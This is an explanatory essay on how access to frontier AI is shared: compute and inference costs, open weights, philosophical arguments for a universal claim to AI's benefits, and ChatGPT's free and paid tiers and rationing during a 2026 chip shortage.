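# Distributing access to advanced AI: free access, auctions, open weights and centralised control

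## What can be shared, and what limits the supply

Distributing access to advanced AI means deciding who may use frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), how much they may use them, and on what terms. Companies make most of these decisions today through prices and usage limits, and governments make some. Frontier models cost a great deal to build and run, and they can be misused. A model that helps a programmer find faults in a hospital's software can also help an attacker find them. Proposals for handling the cost and the risk of misuse range from free access for everybody to a single central project, with auctions, equal shares, published models and lists of approved users in between.

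### Building a model and running it

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at those numbers through training. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Developers feed the model huge quantities of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors in its output. The first phase of training uses the most computation, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later phases refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone who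 has them can run and alter the model.

Inference is running a finished model to answer a request. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes charging by the token as the industry's standard practice. In early 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens that a customer's program sent to its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $15 per million tokens that the model returned.

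Training and inference both need compute, meaning the chips and the data centres, electricity and software that keep them working. Most users rely on the provider's compute and reach the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. A shop can use an API to build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. Because the provider keeps the weights, it can monitor how people use the model and cut off their access. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These are called open weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

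Others can copy some of a model's ability even when its weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it lets others follow cheaply.

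### Copying weights and using compute

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, as with a recipe but not a loaf of bread. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI built by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this distinction to the two kinds of cost above. Training is a fixed cost that yields a non-rival good, because anyone who has the weights can make any number of copies without training the model again. Inference is a recurring cost, because each use of the model takes compute.

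Compute is a rival good, because capacity used for one person's request is unavailable to everyone else. A chip usually processes many people's requests at once, but its capacity is limited.

Publishing a model does not give anyone the machines to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (whether a model is available) from access (whether a given person can use it in practice), and works out the cost of the hardware needed for access. One of its examples is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that was among the strongest of its kind in early 2025. Its 405 billion weights take two bytes each in their original form, so they fill 810 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. Loading the model therefore takes eleven chips, and a twelfth provides working memory for the longest inputs the model can handle.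 At about $25,000 a chip, that comes to $300,000, before servers, electricity and staff. Storing each weight less precisely, in one byte, reduces the minimum to eight chips and $200,000.

Customers could instead have paid $16 per million tokens for the same model's output. At that price, the $300,000 would have bought nearly 19 billion tokens. Solaiman and colleagues note that the high upfront cost often leads users of open models to rent machines or use an API instead. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, lists the costs that replace the API fee for organisations that run their own copy: compute, engineering, maintenance, and checking the results.

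The hardware barrier is lower for small models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that organisations without specialised chips can download versions small enough for conventional servers and adapt them to their needs, and that some distilled models run on a personal computer. Publishing weights therefore gives people without a data centre a model they can use, though a weaker one.

An AI company can use the same chips to serve users or to help build its next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Over that year, roughly half of its compute went to serving users and the rest to research and training. If the same split held in December, OpenAI was serving around a billion users with the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s, or one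 for every 1,150 people. To give those users more capacity, it would have had to take chips from research and training or obtain more of them.

Getting more chips usually means renting them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, and the stock tripled during 2025.

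Money alone cannot speed up the production of AI chips at will, because each chip needs three things that few factories make: processors manufactured by the most advanced methods, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and specialised packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI calculates that four chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of the packaging and the memory in 2025. Packaging was the bottleneck at the start of that year, but memory became the bottleneck as manufacturers expanded packaging capacity. In *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, Herbst (2026) reports that the head of one memory company thinks supply is unlikely to catch up with demand before late 2028.

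### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three things that can be shared. The report is about sharing between countries, but the division works just as well within one.

One option is to share the resources used to build AI: compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. Governments might pool their chips, as European states pool money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or pay part of a developer's cloud bill. Recipients can then build their own models, suited to their languages and problems. But each of these resources is of little use on its own; chips, for example, do not help a team that has no engineers to use them.

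Access to finished AI can be shared through an app, an API or downloadable weights. A government or company can widen that access by making models cheaper to run, subsidising some users, or charging poorer users less. Recipients don't have to pay to develop the model, but they get it largely as its developer made it unless they have the weights and the means to change them.

The last of the three is the money that AI earns. A company could give away part of its profits, or a government could tax them and distribute the revenue. Dennis and colleagues see flexibility as the great advantage of this approach, since people can spend cash on AI or on something they need more. But cash can do only so much to widen access, because compute is rival. While chips are short and manufacturers can't yet add more capacity, spending this money on AI will mostly change who gets the existing capacity and raise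 its price.

The three categories overlap. For example, a grant of cloud compute is a resource if the recipient uses it to train a model, but it is access if they only want to run one.

### Which model, and how much of it

Access to AI can vary widely between people, partly because they use different models. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), which advises physicists on what to buy, favours open models in principle for their price and privacy, but finds them less useful in practice for general work in theoretical physics. It cites common estimates that open models trail frontier models by six months to a year.

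Whether such a lag matters depends on the use. A pupil revising for an exam loses little by it, while a bank whose attackers have the newer model might lose a lot. The lag also matters less for price, because models that are good but not the best quickly become cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates by Epoch AI that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, with about 40 typical of the middle of the range. At that middle rate, a job that costs $40 this year costs $1 next year. Access to good models therefore tends to spread even if nobody plans it, but access to the best model does not, because a newer one has replaced it by the time it is cheap.

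The other difference is quantity. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025, Google let programmers use its Gemini 1.5 Pro model for free through its API, up to 50 requests a day. That is plenty for someone with a few questions, but a program that sends the model hundreds of requests to finish one piece of work would far exceed the limit.

Until recently, more use meant more answers of the same quality. This changed when developers found that a model gives better answers to hard questions if it can spend more compute on each, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning or by trying many solutions and keeping the best. *GATE* puts the trade in a formula. If *C* is the compute that went into training and the model then uses *k* times the normal amount of compute on a task, it performs about as well as a model trained with

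*C* × *k*^(1/*m*)

where *m* lies somewhere between 1 and 2. Take *m* = 2 and let a user spend 100 times the normal amount: the square root of 100 is 10, so the answer is as good as one from a model with ten times the training compute. The trade has limits. Most single techniques stretch it by a factor of 10 to 100, and some problems stay out of a small model's reach however long it runs.

Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that for a while about a dollar a day bought rich and poor users the same quality of AI assistance. He compares this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the man on the corner drink the same Coca-Cola. Then OpenAI began charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most compute per answer. Ord also argues that open weights are worth less to their users if good answers need a lot of compute, because the users have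 to supply it.

The size of the gap between light and heavy users depends on where developers put their compute. Ord describes one future in which most of the growth in compute goes into answering questions, and another in which companies spend it during training, using long and expensive reasoning to produce material from which the next model learns. In the second, the company would have paid for much of the improvement in advance, so light users would benefit too. Bengio and colleagues, writing a year later, find that recent gains have come from both sources, so the gap is probably real but smaller than Ord's first scenario alone would imply.

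### Five tests for a method of sharing

Dennis and colleagues list several worries about sharing AI. Wider access may help people who want to do harm. Recipients may come to depend on a supplier who can then put pressure on them. Taking chips away from the leading developers may delay new models that would have benefited everyone, including the recipients. The last three tests below are based on these worries, while the first two come up whenever people divide something scarce.

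1. A method is efficient if each hour of compute goes to the use where it is worth most.
2. It is fair if nobody gets less than the share to which he or she has a moral claim.
3. It is safe if it keeps people from using AI to do serious harm.
4. It keeps power dispersed if no company, government or small group can use its control of AI to dominate everyone else.
5. It preserves incentives if somebody still has good reason to pay for building the next model.

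## Whether everyone has a moral claim to benefit

A way of sharing AI can be unfair to someone only if that person has a moral claim to a share. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has such a claim. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to provide the benefit, though they write in their own names.

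The "Central Claim" is that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. Advanced technologies here are those that transform many parts of life and could do enormous good, as electricity did and AI may. Material benefit for everyone is a demanding standard. A chatbot that is free online, for example, does nothing directly for the about two billion people who have no internet access. The claim covers only benefits, not whether people also have a right to help govern the technology.

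### The forceps and the seat belt

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions. The first is obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed in the early 1600s. Until then, doctors facing a complicated birth had relied on dangerous operations, including caesareans that often killed the mother. For more than three generations, the family hid the instrument in bags and under drapes to protect its business. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device of his own, and within a decade doctors were adopting forceps as standard practice.

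The hiding place also contained a petition to the House of Commons, according to *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, a course of lectures by the physician Robert Gooch. In it one of the Chamberlens lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused, and hinted that he would disclose his secret if Parliament paid him. So he may have been willing to sell the secret but had no buyer.

The other invention is the three-point seat belt, which Nils Bohlin designed at Volvo in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent free of royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh estimate that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. But free permission wasn't enough by itself. By Volvo's own account, most customers and the rest of the industry took several more years to accept the belt. Lemelson-MIT's short biography *Nils Bohlin* adds that his 1967 analysis of 28,000 accidents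 helped bring about an American rule requiring the belts in front seats.

Seat belts are an imperfect comparison for AI. A car maker that has the design can make seat belts cheaply. Openly releasing an AI model's weights would benefit fewer people, because weights are of little use without compute.

### Five arguments for a universal claim

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue from the premise that people have rights to basic goods such as food, health care, education and shelter. If a technology is the only or best feasible way to secure one of these goods, as a medicine can be during an epidemic, people who lack the good have a claim on the technology. They concede that AI isn't yet necessary in this sense for most of its uses, but they expect the content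 of the rights to grow. For example, if AI makes much better schooling possible, children will have a right to a higher minimum standard of schooling.

One objection to this human rights argument is that governments, not technology companies, have the duty to secure people's rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when governments fail, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. They also accept that the argument gives a strong claim to people who lack basic necessities such as food, but doesn't entitle people whose basic needs are already met to better AI.

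The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. Its most demanding version relies on act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must do whatever has the best overall results. Many philosophers reject that theory because it requires too much of people and may permit sacrificing some people for others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use a weaker premise: if you can do something extraordinarily good while giving up little, you ought to do it. Developers of advanced technology are often in that position, so they ought to share the benefits.

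One difficulty is that frontier AI is very expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should weigh a cost against the good it does, and that the potential good is vast. They acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too. If it does, beneficence supports a stronger duty to share knowledge and small models, where that is safe, than to provide scarce compute for the best models.

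The argument from luck starts with inequalities such as those in child mortality. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. Luck egalitarians think it unfair that some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own. Ronald Dworkin's equality of resources is one such theory. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that fortunate people should help to reduce this unfairness, and that access to major technologies strongly affects a country's prospects. It follows that those who control AI should use it to make people's chances fairer, whatever caused the inequality.

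Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for sharing technology instead of money because technology is an unusually powerful way to even out people's chances, and rich countries aren't making the transfers that would do so. If those countries did send enough cash, bad luck would give no special reason to send AI as well. A critic can also agree that bad luck is unfair but deny that people who didn't cause it have a duty to correct it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly keep their position here and rely on their other arguments. They describe the argument from bad luck as applying to everyone, which seems too strong, since it gives no claim to a person born healthy and rich in Zurich.

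Their argument from shared knowledge is closer to how developers make AI. Modern systems depend on centuries of mathematics and science, and developers train them on huge amounts of public writing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that people who take from this common stock should give something back, which is a long-standing norm among scientists. They also conclude that everyone who contributes to the effort today should get a fair return, including miners, the teachers who educate the engineers and the taxpayers who fund the laboratories.

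Even if people owe nothing for a benefit that simply comes their way, that doesn't excuse AI companies, which deliberately collect public knowledge on an industrial scale to sell the result. It is harder to show that everyone has contributed, since young children and the inhabitants of remote islands probably haven't. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace the contributions person by person, so the best practical course is to make sure that everyone benefits. Their reply supports benefiting everyone as a rule of thumb, but the islander still has a weaker claim than the miner.

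The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* gives further objections to arguments of this kind. Lysander Spooner asked in 1855 how society could come to own ideas that individuals had produced. The philosopher Adam Moore thinks the argument would wrongly imply that students don't deserve good grades for good essays, since they learn from others too. Moore's point works best against people who deny that inventors deserve anything special, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't deny. A stronger objection to their argument is that inventors have already paid for shared knowledge, for example through the cost of their education. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that companies pay wages and taxes, but doubt that these payments reward all contributors fairly. They give examples but don't estimate the shortfall, so it is hard to tell how much this argument adds.

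Their last argument concerns the world economy. Many philosophers think that a country's main institutions must distribute advantages fairly, because people cooperate through them, can't opt out of them and are affected by them throughout life. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that global trade and finance now share these features. They consider the present system unjust, citing trade rules that protect industries in rich countries and arrangements that let political elites take the proceeds of a country's natural resources. They argue that those who benefit from the system and have the power to improve it should help to do so, and that this includes AI developers.

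Philosophers disagree about how demanding justice between countries should be. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy fails even the milder standards, given that hunger affects about 650 million people. Their argument depends on the injustice continuing, but not on who helped to make AI, as the argument from shared knowledge does. The most direct remedy for unfair trade rules is to change them.

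Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't regard any of the five arguments as conclusive, but they think the arguments overlap enough to support a universal claim in most cases. The arguments do overlap, but less than the list suggests, because they favour different people. Concern for basic needs and bad luck favours the poorest, while fair return favours contributors. Beneficence is almost the only argument that applies to a comfortable person who contributed nothing. Together, the arguments make a good case for giving everybody something, but the case for giving the world's poor a lot is much stronger.

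### What developers may keep

The best-known argument for the developer's side comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He asks us to imagine that everyone begins with a fair share of money. A million people then each pay an extra 25 cents to see the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) stresses, people buy a ticket only if it is worth the extra money to them. If the starting point was fair and every payment was voluntary, it is hard to see who could object to the result. An AI company could make the same argument about what its subscribers pay.

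*Anarchy, State and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) sets a limit on ownership, adapted from John Locke. Nobody may permanently take an unowned thing if that leaves others worse off because they can no longer use it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore can't charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may set his own terms for selling it, even if people need it to live. They can still get the chemicals, and without him they would have had no drug.

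As the maker of a model, a frontier developer looks more like the researcher than the owner of the water hole. The comparison fits compute less well, since a company that buys many chips leaves fewer for everyone else. Even so, Nozick's limit would rarely apply, because it concerns someone who acquires the whole supply of a necessity. He doesn't object to ordinary competition between buyers.

Nozick's view of patents is less helpful to developers. He thinks that people who independently invent the same thing should be free to use and sell it, and that a patent should last roughly as long as others would have taken to make the discovery themselves. If open models trail the frontier by six months to a year, an exclusive right to a given level of AI ability would be short by this standard. The estimate is rough because some followers learn by distilling the leader's model. Nozick foresaw a version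 of this difficulty, noting that once people know of an invention, it is unclear what counts as discovering it independently.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh challenge the first step of the libertarian case. Owning yourself mainly affects you, but owning an invention puts everyone else under a duty to leave it alone, and they see no easy explanation of how one person's work could create that duty. It is even harder to explain if other people helped or have claims of their own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject a developer's right to keep all the benefit, but they allow larger returns for larger contributions, and Article 27 itself protects the "moral and material interests" of authors. Someone who accepts Nozick's premises will still think that sharing is generous but not obligatory, so the disagreement on this point is fundamental.

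### The need to reward invention

A more practical objection concerns incentives and doesn't depend on what anybody deserves. If competitors can copy a model for a small fraction of what it cost to train, they can undercut the company that paid for the training. Investors who expect this will put their money elsewhere, and then there will be no new model to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this concern as the usual modern justification for patents and copyright in English-speaking countries.

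Economists disagree about how much protection inventors need. Fritz Machlup concluded in 1958 that nobody could say with certainty whether the patent system did more good than harm. Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that being first to market, keeping secrets and selling related services reward inventors enough. Others think the evidence now firmly supports protection. How much inventors need seems to vary between industries.

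The incentive argument is also a poor defence of secrecy. A patent holder gets a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention, whereas a trade secret can last indefinitely and teaches the public nothing. Closed weights are secret, as the Chamberlens' forceps were, but customers can pay to use the model, and there may be safety reasons to keep the weights closed.

Governments can also reward inventors without letting them restrict the use of their inventions. They can fund research and make the results public, or pay a prize once an invention's value is clear. Parliament could have bought the forceps with such a prize. A prize for a frontier model would have to cover the cost of training, and someone would still have to pay to run the model.

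Ordinary markets already spread most of the gains from invention. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that, after the Second World War, innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation as profits beyond a normal return on their investment. Defenders of markets can fairly say that the public did well without a special claim to benefit. But the estimate is an average across many industries, and a few companies that control a scarce technology might keep more. The estimate also does not show how much of the gain reached the poor.

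### Benefit, access and a civil right

Everyone could have a claim to benefit from AI without having a claim to use it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call their position "mechanism agnostic". Companies could meet the claim by offering free or subsidised use, or by selling access at prices people can afford. Developers could publish models, governments could provide services that use AI, and a fund could pay out part of the profits. A villager who never touches a chatbot might benefit because her clinic uses one, or because she receives cash. The benefit has to reach her, but which method does that best is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between technologies.

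*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a right to access AI itself, an idea close to OpenAI's "Right to AI". It argues that people increasingly need AI for education, work and public services, and that companies build it from knowledge the public produced. Copyrights and patents eventually expire, and public libraries let people read regardless of income. The paper argues that AI should be available on similar terms.

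The right is "intergenerational" because Crowcroft and colleagues pair it with limits on energy use, so that generous access now doesn't harm people later. When capacity is short, they suggest dividing it by a fairness rule such as max-min fairness, which raises the smallest allocations first. Suppose three people want 2, 4 and 10 hours of compute and only 12 are available. The first two get all they asked for, and the third gets the remaining 6.

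Their forecast of shortage is less well supported than the rule. It is a thought experiment which assumes that 1.47 billion phones might each send 60 AI requests a second at peak, or 88 billion a second in all. They also recognise that the library comparison is imperfect, because providing AI takes much more energy and compute. A legal right to AI would therefore have to state how much use it guarantees and of which models, since a claim to benefit does not settle either question by itself.

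## Free and paid tiers offered by companies

Most people who use AI today get it through a company's app, and most of them pay nothing. The company offers a free tier, usually with a weaker model or a usage limit, and sells better versions. ChatGPT is the largest example. More than 1.2 billion people were using it each week in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

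Only about one in twenty ChatGPT users pays, according to *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (数码速览, 2026), a column on a Chinese news portal. It put subscribers at about 50 million in August, when ChatGPT had just over a billion weekly users. The share is a rough guide, since OpenAI didn't supply it.

### What a free user gets

People who use ChatGPT without a subscription get a model called Luna and can't pick another. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a guide to the free tier, describes Luna as the smallest model in its family. Free users had GPT-5.6 Luna from August, and OpenAI began moving them to GPT-6 Luna on October 8, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). For harder questions, free users can press a "Think" button to give Luna more time.

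In August 2026, OpenAI removed the fixed limit on free ChatGPT users' text questions, subject to safeguards against abuse. A year earlier, free users could send GPT-5 ten messages every five hours and then had to use a "mini" version, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*. *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026) found the same ten-message limit still in force in April 2026.

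In 2025, free users had a ten-message limit but used the same GPT-5 as subscribers. OpenAI now gives them unlimited use of a smaller model and reserves a larger one, Sol, for subscribers. This change benefits free users who ask many simple questions. A free user with one hard question a day probably has a better model than a year ago, but is further behind subscribers.

Free users still face limits on anything beyond text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits for file uploads, images, voice and data analysis. Engadget also reports limits on Deep Research, which searches the web at length, and on two agents: Codex, which writes software, and Work, which carries out office tasks. A user who reaches a limit has to subscribe or wait for it to reset. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the exact numbers. Treating text and tools differently makes economic sense, because the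 speed at which people type and read limits how much they can chat, but not how much agents can do.

OpenAI can give free users less access at busy times. Its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, which describes the rules before August, warned that free limits could vary with "market, system conditions" and other factors. Subscribers to the two cheapest paid plans had a stated allowance of 160 messages every three hours, so the free allowance was easier to shrink. *What is ChatGPT Go?* still warns buyers of the cheapest paid plan about "temporary restrictions during high demand".

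OpenAI may show the user an advertisement below the answer. It may also use the conversation to train future models unless the user changes a setting.

### What the paid tiers add

ChatGPT has five paid plans for individuals. OpenAI gives the US prices of the cheaper ones in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* and covers the rest in *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

| Plan | US price per month | Models for chat | Ads | What it adds to the plan above it in this table |
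|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Yes | |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | Yes | More images, file uploads and data analysis |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | No | A larger model, and some use of the strongest one, GPT-6 Astra |
| Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6 Sol and Astra | No | Astra in ordinary chat, and more use of the agents |
| Pro 200 | $200 | GPT-6 Sol and Astra | No | More use |
| Pro 500 | $500 | GPT-6 Sol and Astra | No | The most use, and the fastest answers |

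The $8 plan offers more use of the free tier's model, and access to a better model starts at $20. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, Plus subscribers can use Astra only inside the Work and Codex agents, and they need a Pro or business plan to use it in chat. Plans above $100 differ in the amount of use they allow and in speed.

Anthropic's cheapest paid plan, Claude Pro, also costs $20 a month, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, but most of Anthropic's customers are businesses. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 27.4% for Google's Gemini and 36.6% for ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, uses figures from Anthropic's October application to sell shares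 on the stock market to show how unevenly people use AI at work. The filing lists 11,900 customers who spend more than $100,000, while users at large companies who don't write code average under $75 a month.

### Who pays for free use

Once a company has written a word processor, another copy costs it almost nothing. In *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay on who will get frontier AI, Leicht argues that this is why software makers such as Microsoft were glad to serve every market they could reach, whereas AI companies must pay for more compute with each new user.

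By a rough calculation, the average OpenAI user took up about $17 of computing a year at the end of 2025. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) uses a rental price of $2.29 an hour for one H100 chip in February 2026, or about $20,000 a year, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had one such chip for every 1,150 users. A typical free user probably costs much less than $17, because some of those chips served subscribers and businesses, who use more, and a company that rents chips by the hundred thousand should get a discount. Even at a few dollars each, a billion users would cost billions of dollars a year.

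Advertisers pay part of the cost of OpenAI's free tier. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about $1 a year per weekly user. OpenAI says the ads help keep the free tier available, but they probably cover much less than its full cost.

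Subscribers bring in more. If 50 million people each paid the American price of Go, they would pay $4.8 billion a year. Many subscribers pay more than that price, though some pay less because OpenAI sets local prices for Go in some countries. But subscribers also use far more computing than free users, so their payments may not cover the cost of free use. Leicht thinks the leading developers subsidise even their consumer subscriptions.

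Investors cover any shortfall and let companies order chips years before customers pay for them. Anthropic no longer seems to need investors for its daily costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 and still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. But it has promised to spend about $800 billion on compute.

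Users also give companies their data in return for access, as their conversations help train the next model. This costs them no money and they can opt out without losing the service, so it is the least burdensome of the four things they give in return. Its monetary value is also the hardest to estimate.

### The compute shortage of 2026

By May 2026, Leicht was describing a "compute crunch" in which leading developers repeatedly ran short of chips and cut back what they offered. Anthropic was so short that it sought space in others' data centres, including those of its rival xAI. In June, Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, listed a reported contract under which Anthropic would pay xAI $1.25 billion a month. That would be nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, which averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year, based on the total in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows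 $16.3bn of revenue*.

The filing also showed that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell its models to their own customers. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more compute than it has ordered. Orders this large take time to fill because of a memory shortage, which one manufacturer expects to last until late 2028.

Providers can ration access in several ways, and OpenAI's plans in 2026 provide examples of most of them. On September 29, OpenAI emailed subscribers to its $200 plan to announce a lower allowance for Work and Codex. It also stopped selling that plan for a time. According to OpenAI's *Luna Reserve in Codex and ChatGPT Work*, some subscribers who use up their allowance can continue with a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Faster service also uses up the allowance more quickly, at 2.5 times the normal rate for an agent in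 "Fast" mode and eight times in "Ultrafast".

OpenAI later cancelled the September cut, doubled the lower allowance and put the $200 plan back on sale, with the $500 plan above it. It is hard to tell from this how short of chips OpenAI was, because a company may also cut an allowance to make a more expensive plan look attractive. The year's limits all applied to agents and large models. Free text chat became unlimited during the shortage, presumably because a small model answering typed questions uses so little capacity.

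### Two trends in price

People who expect AI to become cheap for everyone usually point to the rapid fall in the price of a fixed level of ability. A recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which the company describes as nearly as capable as its Astra model in coding and professional work, at a fifth of the price per token.

Leicht objects that this is weak evidence about the price of the best model. The abilities of this year's leading model may be very cheap next year, but the next leading model needn't be cheaper than this one was. He thinks frontier abilities have been getting more expensive for years, though he gives no series of prices to support this, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Anthropic told investors that its Claude Opus 5.5 does a task for about 40% less than Opus 5 did, so a newer and better large model can cost its users less. But OpenAI's most expensive plan for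 individuals cost $200 when the company introduced Go and costs $500 now.

The safest conclusion is that competition and better engineering reliably lower the price of abilities that many companies can match, while the price of an ability that only one or two companies have is under less downward pressure. Leicht argues that the price of the best model matters because a firm whose competitors have it can't make do with last year's model. The $500 plan doesn't fit this argument neatly, because it offers more usage and faster responses than the $100 plan but not a more capable version of Astra.

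### Charging for speed

McDougall and Sankaralingam, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, ask how a company should price AI when some customers are in a hurry and others aren't. Fast service is expensive to provide because processing more requests together on a chip lowers the cost of each one but makes every customer in the batch wait longer.

In their model, a single seller faces customers who differ in how many tasks they have, how much they dislike waiting, and their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would give for something. The seller can't observe any of this. A customer values one completed task at

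*w* × *x*^α × *y*^β × (*L*max − *L*)^γ

where *w* is willingness to pay, *x* and *y* are the tokens going in and coming out, *L* is how long the answer takes, and *L*max is the longest wait the customer can tolerate. The exponents α and β set how much extra tokens add. The exponent γ measures impatience. Doubling the time left before the deadline raises the value of the task by about 7% for a customer with γ = 0.1, and by about 32% for one with γ = 0.4.

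The seller offers an economy tier on H100 chips, at $18.32 an hour for a set of eight, and a premium tier on newer B200 chips, at $30.32. The newer chips have their biggest advantage when batches are small. In the paper's illustration, they are 1.5 times as fast as the H100s with a single request but only 1.2 times as fast with 64 together. Impatient customers gain more from the newer chips because they value speed more and because they prefer small batches, where the speed advantage is larger.

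Charging extra for an upgrade lets customers sort themselves by urgency. Suppose the upgrade is worth $5 to a customer in a hurry and $2 to a patient one. If the seller charges $3 extra, only the first customer upgrades, and the seller doesn't have to ask how urgent the work is. The method only requires that the upgrade be worth more to impatient customers. McDougall and Sankaralingam tested this with measurements of chip speed for an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, and it held in 87 of 105 combinations of assumptions. Most of the failures came where customers valued the work at little more than the cost of the chips.

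They then calculated the seller's profit. With customers moderately willing to pay, two tiers earned 26% more than the best single tier if customers could wait 30 seconds, and 66% more if they could wait 100 seconds. When customers could wait only ten seconds, two tiers earned 20% less than serving everyone on the older H100s, whose lower price then outweighed the newer chips' speed. The gains also mostly disappeared when customers were willing to pay ten times as much, because the premium chips then suited all of them. The 26% and 66% gains are therefore simulated results under favourable conditions.

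McDougall and Sankaralingam compare only what the seller earns, which doesn't show whether users benefit. Some of the extra profit comes from putting patient customers on cheaper chips, which wastes less, and those customers could share in the saving. But under the paper's formulas, the seller deliberately gives some customers less than it could, so as to earn the most from those who are willing to pay a lot. If willingness to pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100, the seller serves a customer at $75 as though the figure were $50, and turns away everyone below $50, even though the first small amount of service costs almost nothing to supply in this model. No one is turned away in the simulations because they use ranges such as 50 to 100, where the least willing customer is exactly at the cut-off.

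Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so a banker with a trivial question may buy the fast tier while a nurse with an urgent one waits. The model assumes that impatience and willingness to pay are unrelated, that the seller has no competitors, and that it never runs out of capacity. The last assumption is a poor fit for 2026. Sorting customers by patience gives fast chips to those who will pay most for speed, which is one meaning of efficiency. Auctioning priority would have the same aim. OpenAI sorts customers less finely than the theory suggests, because it reserves Ultrafast for the $500 plan, and a Plus subscriber with a single urgent job has to buy a whole month of that plan.

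### The case for company tiers

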